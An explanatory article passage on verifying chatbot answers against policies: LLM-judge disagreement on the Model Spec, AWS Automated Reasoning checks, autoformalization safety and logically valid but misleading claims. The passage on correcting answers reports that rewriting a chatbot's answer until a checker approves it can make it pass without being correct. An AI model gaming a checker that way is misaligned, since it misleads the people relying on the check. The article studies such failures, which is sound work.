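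Judges also interpret vague rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 replies followed it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%. Agreement among the three was only moderate, at 0.42 after allowing for chance. The prompts deliberately set one value against another, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

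In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge, o3, accepted the reply because it contained nothing false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The rule required factual accuracy, but its wording left unclear whether an omission could break it. The rule's writer could replace it with "the reply contains no false scientific claims", or add "the reply mentions any major theory it leaves out", and a checker could test either one.

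Rewording doesn't help when two rules conflict. The Model Spec requires models to assume users have good intentions, but also restricts information that could be dangerous. For some requests, Zhang and colleagues found that answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule about good intentions. If each rule has its own check, every reply to these requests will fail at least one, unless the document gives one rule priority.

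## Company policies: translating rules into logic and using a solver

NSVIF's solver only combines yes-or-no answers. When the policy itself is translated into logic, a solver can also work out what several rules together imply about a particular case. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. A company uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook, and the service checks a chatbot's answers against it.

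### From a document to rules and variables

Language models turn the document into a policy model, which consists of variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a company where full-time employees are eligible for parental leave once they have worked there for more than 12 months. The policy model needs three variables: isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths (a whole number) and eligibleForParentalLeave (true or false). The rule is:

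isFullTime ∧ (tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Each variable also has an English description, which language models later use to match an employee's words to the variable. According to AWS, these descriptions affect the accuracy of the translation more than anything else. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked," a model may fail to convert two years into 24 months. A good description specifies the unit, the conversion and the value for new employees.

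Most rules should contain an "if". A rule that consists only of eligibleForParentalLeave makes every employee eligible, so any question from someone who isn't eligible will contradict the policy.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues describes it in more detail. The system splits a long document into passages, has a model translate each one into logic, and merges variables whose embeddings are similar. If it fails to merge two variables for length of service, an employee's question may set one while the rule depends on the other.

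A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, more than most companies would want to read. To help, the service displays the rules in simple English, warns about contradictory rules and unused variables, and generates test cases.

### Checking an answer about parental leave

Suppose a full-time employee who has worked at the company for 18 months asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The check has two steps:

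1. **Translate:** Language models turn the question into facts (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and the answer into a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true).
2. **Validate:** The solver looks for values of the variables that fit the rules and the facts but make the claim false. There are none, because the rule makes anyone with these facts eligible. The claim therefore follows, and the result is "valid".

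This is an entailment test in which the policy and the facts together form the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. (AWS calls the facts "premises".) The table uses the parental-leave rule to show the four results the solver can give.

| Facts | Claim | Result | What the solver found | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid | The rules and facts imply the claim | Entailment |
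| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid | The rules and facts imply that the claim is false | Contradiction |
| 18 months | Eligible | Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Neutral |
| Both full-time and not full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Impossible | The facts can't all be true under the rules | None |

For a satisfiable claim, the solver also returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. In the third row, the employee works full-time in one scenario and part-time in the other, so the chatbot can ask her which is correct. An NLI model's neutral label doesn't include this information.

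The system has to check for impossible facts first, because otherwise it could prove that the employee in the last row is both eligible and ineligible. The policy can also contradict itself, for example if one rule gives all employees holiday and another gives it to none.

Three more results, illustrated in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, mean the solver reached no verdict. "Translation ambiguous" means the wording has no clear meaning in logic, as in "Can they take leave?" when nobody has said who "they" are. "No translations" means some or all of the text matches none of the variables, as with a question about the weather. "Too complex" means the text contains too much to process in time.

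An answer with several claims gets the worst result among its claims, so one wrong claim can fail a long answer. From worst to best, the order is "translation ambiguous", "impossible", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "valid".

A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission and come in packs of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. There is also a 10% tax.

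A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot says no. That is correct without credits, when the total is $35.75, but wrong with 15 credits, which lower it to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable." Two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid.

Because the premise includes the policy, the check detects an omission only if the truth of the claim depends on what is missing. If the company also requires the chatbot to mention the application deadline, that requirement needs a separate check with the chatbot's answer as the premise.

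### Sound validation, fallible translation

The solver's step is mathematically sound, so the result is correct if the translations are. But language models produce the translations, and nothing guarantees that these are correct. If customers get an unexpected result and are sure their rules are right, AWS advises them to look for the error in the translation.

To catch translation errors, the service has several models translate the question and answer independently. The system that An and colleagues tested uses three translations, which a solver compares. The confidence score is the share of translations that support a given reading. By default, all three must agree, or the service returns "translation ambiguous". This resembles semantic entropy, except that a solver decides exactly whether two formulas are equivalent. However, if all the models mistranslate the text in the same way, the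 confidence score is still 1.0.

Disagreement among repeated translations is a useful warning that the most common one may be wrong. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each text into logic ten times and grouped the equivalent translations. When one group was much larger than the rest, it was likely to contain the correct translation. As disagreement grew, the correct translation was more often in a smaller group, though usually still in one of the two largest.

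They used these groups to train a small model with 7 billion parameters. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, its first translation was equivalent to the reference formula 44% of the time, up from 16% before training. Even with ten attempts, it produced a correct formula for only 55% of the problems. Larger models may do much better, but a company that wants a cheap translator can't yet assume its formulas are correct.

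The solver also checks only the text that the models have translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is fake, the result may be "valid". The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, and AWS advises customers to treat such text as a warning.

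The same gap can hide a claim that the chatbot has added. Suppose the chatbot tells the employee that she is eligible for parental leave and will receive full pay. If the policy model has no variable for pay, the solver checks only her eligibility. AWS's published order of results from worst to best doesn't include "no translations", so the overall result could still be "valid". An entailment test with the whole handbook as the premise should label the promise of full pay neutral if the handbook doesn't mention it.

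AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists other limits. The service works only in US English and doesn't detect off-topic answers or attempts to manipulate the chatbot through hidden instructions. It returns its findings but doesn't block anything, so the company's own software has to show the answer, rewrite it or pass the question to a person.

### Few false approvals, but few approvals

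Bayless and colleagues reported soundness above 99%. An and colleagues define this measure as the share of all decisions that aren't false approvals, which is different from the mathematical soundness of a solver. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, so the figure means little without the share of good answers that the checker approves.

An and colleagues tested the system on 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones, checking each three times. The policy models came directly from the documents, without human corrections. The table compares the system with other checkers, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

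| Checker | Soundness | Good answers passed | Bad answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 98.2% | 57% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 95.2% | 62% |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 94.6% | 63% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 91.2% | 73% |
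| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 78.9% | 83% |

Automated Reasoning checks made the fewest false approvals in the table, 10 compared with 30 for the three LLM judges. But they approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. A third of the test answers were faulty, so that rate would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which isn't what AWS is aiming for. A bank may prefer to have staff review many good answers rather than approve a faulty one that promises a customer a loan at 0% interest. Even so, the system failed to approve 85% of the good answers, and each of those needs a rewrite or human review. The faulty answers are also artificial. An and colleagues made most of them by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory ones, and acknowledge that chatbots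 may make other kinds of mistakes.

Correcting the policy model helps. An and colleagues spent several hours revising the rules that the system had extracted from Ryanair's refund policy, and tested both versions on 62 examples. The share of good answers approved rose from 25% to 45%, and false approvals fell from two to none. About two-thirds of the examples had been available during the revision, and only 18 of the 62 contained faulty answers, so the absence of false approvals is weak evidence.

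One error involved exceptions, which also made contracts difficult. Near the start, the policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later sections make exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The models had translated the general rule without its exceptions. When a test question described a passenger who had been refused boarding, one rule made her eligible for a refund and another made her ineligible. The solver returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers knew what to fix.

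### Using the solver's findings to correct answers

A company can also give the findings to the chatbot and ask it to try again. After three rounds of this on policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system judged valid rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing.

Rewriting an answer until a checker approves it may make the answer more likely to pass without making it more correct. An and colleagues used 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source document. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of them, the three LLM judges approved answers to nine, and three other checkers approved answers to all 14. A strict checker is therefore especially useful when a chatbot gets several attempts.

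The type of feedback also affects how many answers pass. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* used a system called VERIMED to translate a dialysis machine's requirements into logic and check a language model's answers to 65 safety questions against them. With no feedback, 55% of the final answers passed. Giving the model a list of the requirements its answer broke raised this to 80%, and adding a concrete situation in which the answer failed raised it to 98%. The same translated requirements determined which answers counted as correct, so errors in the translation wouldn't show up in these scores.

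### "If" or "only if"?

Sometimes a translation is uncertain because the rule has more than one reading. AWS gives the example of a policy under which employees with at least one year of service get parental leave. It lists as invalid the answer that someone with three months' service is eligible. That label is correct if the rule means that only employees with a year's service get leave. But the formula for parental leave given earlier makes certain employees eligible and leaves everyone else's status open, so the solver would return "satisfiable".

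The wording of a boundary can cause the same trouble. "At least one year" includes someone who has worked for exactly 12 months, but "more than 12 months" doesn't.

VERIMED checks for such problems before anyone relies on the formulas. A language model translates each requirement five times, and a solver tests every pair of translations for equivalence. When two are not equivalent, the solver produces a specific case that they treat differently. For example, the dialysis machine has one threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations gave different results for a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

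This check flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. A language model then rewrote those 12 using the disputed cases, and after that all five translations of every requirement agreed. This shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but the wording may still differ from what the engineers wanted. If the rewrite wrongly put 200 in the lower range, for example, all five translations could still agree, so an engineer still has to read it.

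### Formulas to enforce and formulas to rely on

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), both at AWS, ask what someone will use a formula for instead of looking for the one correct formula.

- A formula that someone **enforces** must be sufficient for the rule. Everything that meets the formula must also meet the rule, or violations will get through.
- A formula that someone **relies on** must be necessary for the rule. Everything that meets the rule must also meet the formula, or people will draw conclusions that the rule doesn't support.

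Suppose the rule is "Cite a peer-reviewed source." A sufficient formula can be stricter than the rule, such as "Cite a peer-reviewed source with a page number," and a necessary formula can be looser, such as "Cite a source."

The distinction also helps with parental leave. In Automated Reasoning checks, the solver draws conclusions from the policy model, so the model's rules should be necessary conditions of the policy, meaning the policy implies them. When the handbook is unclear, the one-way rule is safer. If the company does give leave only to people with a year's service, the one-way rule makes the solver return "satisfiable" for correct refusals, which is a nuisance. But if the model contains "only if" and the handbook doesn't support it, the solver can approve a refusal to someone who may be entitled to leave.

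The translation of the chatbot's claim has to be sufficient, because the solver must prove at least as much as the chatbot said. If the translation leaves out the promise of full pay, the solver proves only part of the answer. The translations of the facts, like those of the rules, have to be necessary. Translating "I have a fake doctor's note" as having a doctor's note fails this condition, because the student's words don't imply that she has a real one.

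### The downward search

Acar and Goldweber illustrate their method with the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several formulas for it:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certificate and token | Every request uses certificates that identify both sides, and carries a signed token authorising payments |
| Certificate and address | Every request uses such certificates and comes from an approved internet address |
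| Certificate | Every request uses such certificates |
| Credentials | Every request has some valid credentials, such as a password-like key, a token or a certificate |
| Credentials on arrival | Every request that actually reaches the service has valid credentials |

A solver checks which formulas imply which others, producing an entailment graph with arrows from stronger formulas to weaker ones. The two formulas at the top of the table each imply "certificate", which implies "credentials", which implies "credentials on arrival". Neither of the top two implies the other.

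The downward search looks for the weakest formula that is still sufficient, so that the company doesn't enforce more than the rule requires. It starts with the strongest formulas and moves down one arrow at a time. Let u be a formula already known to be sufficient and v the weaker one below it. Before moving to v, the search uses a language model to check whether the extra cases that v allows, v ∧ ¬u, meet the rule. If they do, v is sufficient too, because u also allows every other case that v allows.

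The answer depends on the context. If the payment service runs on a trusted internal network with no special regulations, "certificate and token" and "certificate and address" are each sufficient, and the search continues from there.

| Step down | Extra cases | Do they meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and token → certificate | Some requests lack a token | Yes |
| Certificate and address → certificate | Some requests come from unapproved addresses | Yes |
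| Certificate → credentials | Some requests use a key instead of a certificate | Yes |
| Credentials → credentials on arrival | The service doesn't enforce credentials, but every request so far has had them | No |

The search stops at "credentials", which is the formula to enforce. If the service instead handles card payments on an open network, the industry's security standard requires proof that the sender is allowed to make payments. "Certificate and address" then won't work, because no list of approved addresses could cover all legitimate customers. The search starts from "certificate and token" and stops there, because a request without a token would break the rule.

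An upward search finds the strongest formula that is still necessary. It starts with the weakest formula and checks at each step whether the rule guarantees what the next stronger formula adds. On the trusted network, the rule guarantees "credentials on arrival" but doesn't clearly guarantee the standing enforcement that "credentials" adds, so the search stops at once.

The rule is unclear about the cases that fall between the two results. These include a new service that doesn't enforce any credentials and hasn't received any requests. The company can therefore ask the rule's author whether a service must enforce credentials before it has any traffic. For the card-payment service, both searches end at "certificate and token", so the company doesn't need to ask the author anything.

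### How safe were the selected formulas?

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 security and configuration rules for AWS's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the proposed formulas were equivalent, so the choice between them made no difference. For the other 20, an expert judged each selection after trying out configurations on AWS. A selection was unsafe if it allowed a violation of the rule.

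| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same questions to the model, without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Majority vote picks a formula from the largest group of equivalent ones, and its choice was unsafe in 25% of cases. In one case, the rule required logging for all methods (types of request) in part of a cloud service. Four of the ten proposed formulas required logging only if there were any methods, so they would pass if there were none. Three others required at least one method, with logging for all of them. On AWS, having no logging set up counts as a violation, so the larger group was wrong, and the downward search chose a formula from the stricter group of three.

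Universal Self-Consistency shows a language model all the formulas and asks it to pick the one most consistent with the rest. It was unsafe in 10% of cases. Neither method is designed to pick a strict formula, so they are easy to beat on safety.

The version without the graph is a fairer comparison. It asked the same language model directly whether each formula was sufficient and chose the weakest one that passed. It was unsafe in five cases and rejected every formula in six more, even though the right one was available. In three cases it accepted a weaker formula while rejecting a stronger one that implied it, which can't be correct. Asking about the difference between two formulas seems easier for the model than comparing a whole formula with an English sentence.

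Twenty cases are too few to establish a low failure rate. A method that fails on one case in ten would still have about a 12% chance of no failures in 20 cases.

A larger test covered 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules, without background context. A language model flagged 13 of the selected formulas as suspicious, and a manual check confirmed that three were unsafe. Nobody manually checked the other 139, and the same model had guided the search, so more than three may be unsafe.

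The other ten flagged cases had no sufficient formula to choose from. In theory the search should report this, but the tested version treats the strongest formulas as sufficient without checking them. Acar and Goldweber found these cases by hand and treated them as abstentions, so by their count at least 149 of the 152 were safe. Without the manual check, at least 13 of the selected formulas, or 9%, would have been too weak.

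A proof that Acar and Goldweber checked by computer shows that the selected formula is sufficient if the language model never approves a step it should reject, however poor the proposed formulas are. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the result stricter than necessary. To see how often the model meets this condition, they had a solver recheck 30 steps that the model had approved in the 20 cases. The solver found that 22 approvals were right and one was wrong, and it couldn't decide the other seven because some of the context was still in English. The wrong approval didn't affect the selected formula.

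### Sound claims that still mislead

Even with perfect translations, a solver can approve an answer that misleads readers. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give several examples, all based on the known fact that tariffs for France will go up by 10%.

| Claim that follows in logic | What readers will probably infer |
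|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or for some other European countries will go up | Other countries' tariffs might go up |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will go up | If interest rates fall, they won't |
| Tariffs for France might go up | They might not |

The example with "or" resembles Ross's paradox, in which "Post the letter" implies "Post the letter or burn it". The example with "if" is more likely to cause trouble for a company. Suppose a chatbot tells the eligible employee, "If your manager approves, you can take parental leave." If the policy model has a variable for the manager's approval, the solver will classify this as valid, because she can take leave whether or not her manager approves. But she will probably conclude that her manager can refuse.

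Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that people are likely to draw from a claim, and the logic-based checker tests each one. The claim's score is the share of these conclusions that the checker can verify. In the parental-leave example, the model should list "If your manager refuses, you can't take leave." The solver will then find that the employee is still eligible when the manager refuses.

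They haven't tested the idea, and they point out that the language model might list conclusions that are irrelevant or reflect social biases. Using a share as the score also has the same weakness as averaging did for news summaries, because one false conclusion among many barely lowers the score.

Requiring every conclusion to follow from the policy would be too strict. Chan and colleagues note that people reasonably take "The central bank might raise interest rates" to mean that it might not, although the sentence doesn't logically imply this. A tester could instead reject an answer only when the policy contradicts one of the likely conclusions. This test would catch the misleading answer about the manager, but not the claim about other countries' tariffs, which the known fact neither supports nor rules out.
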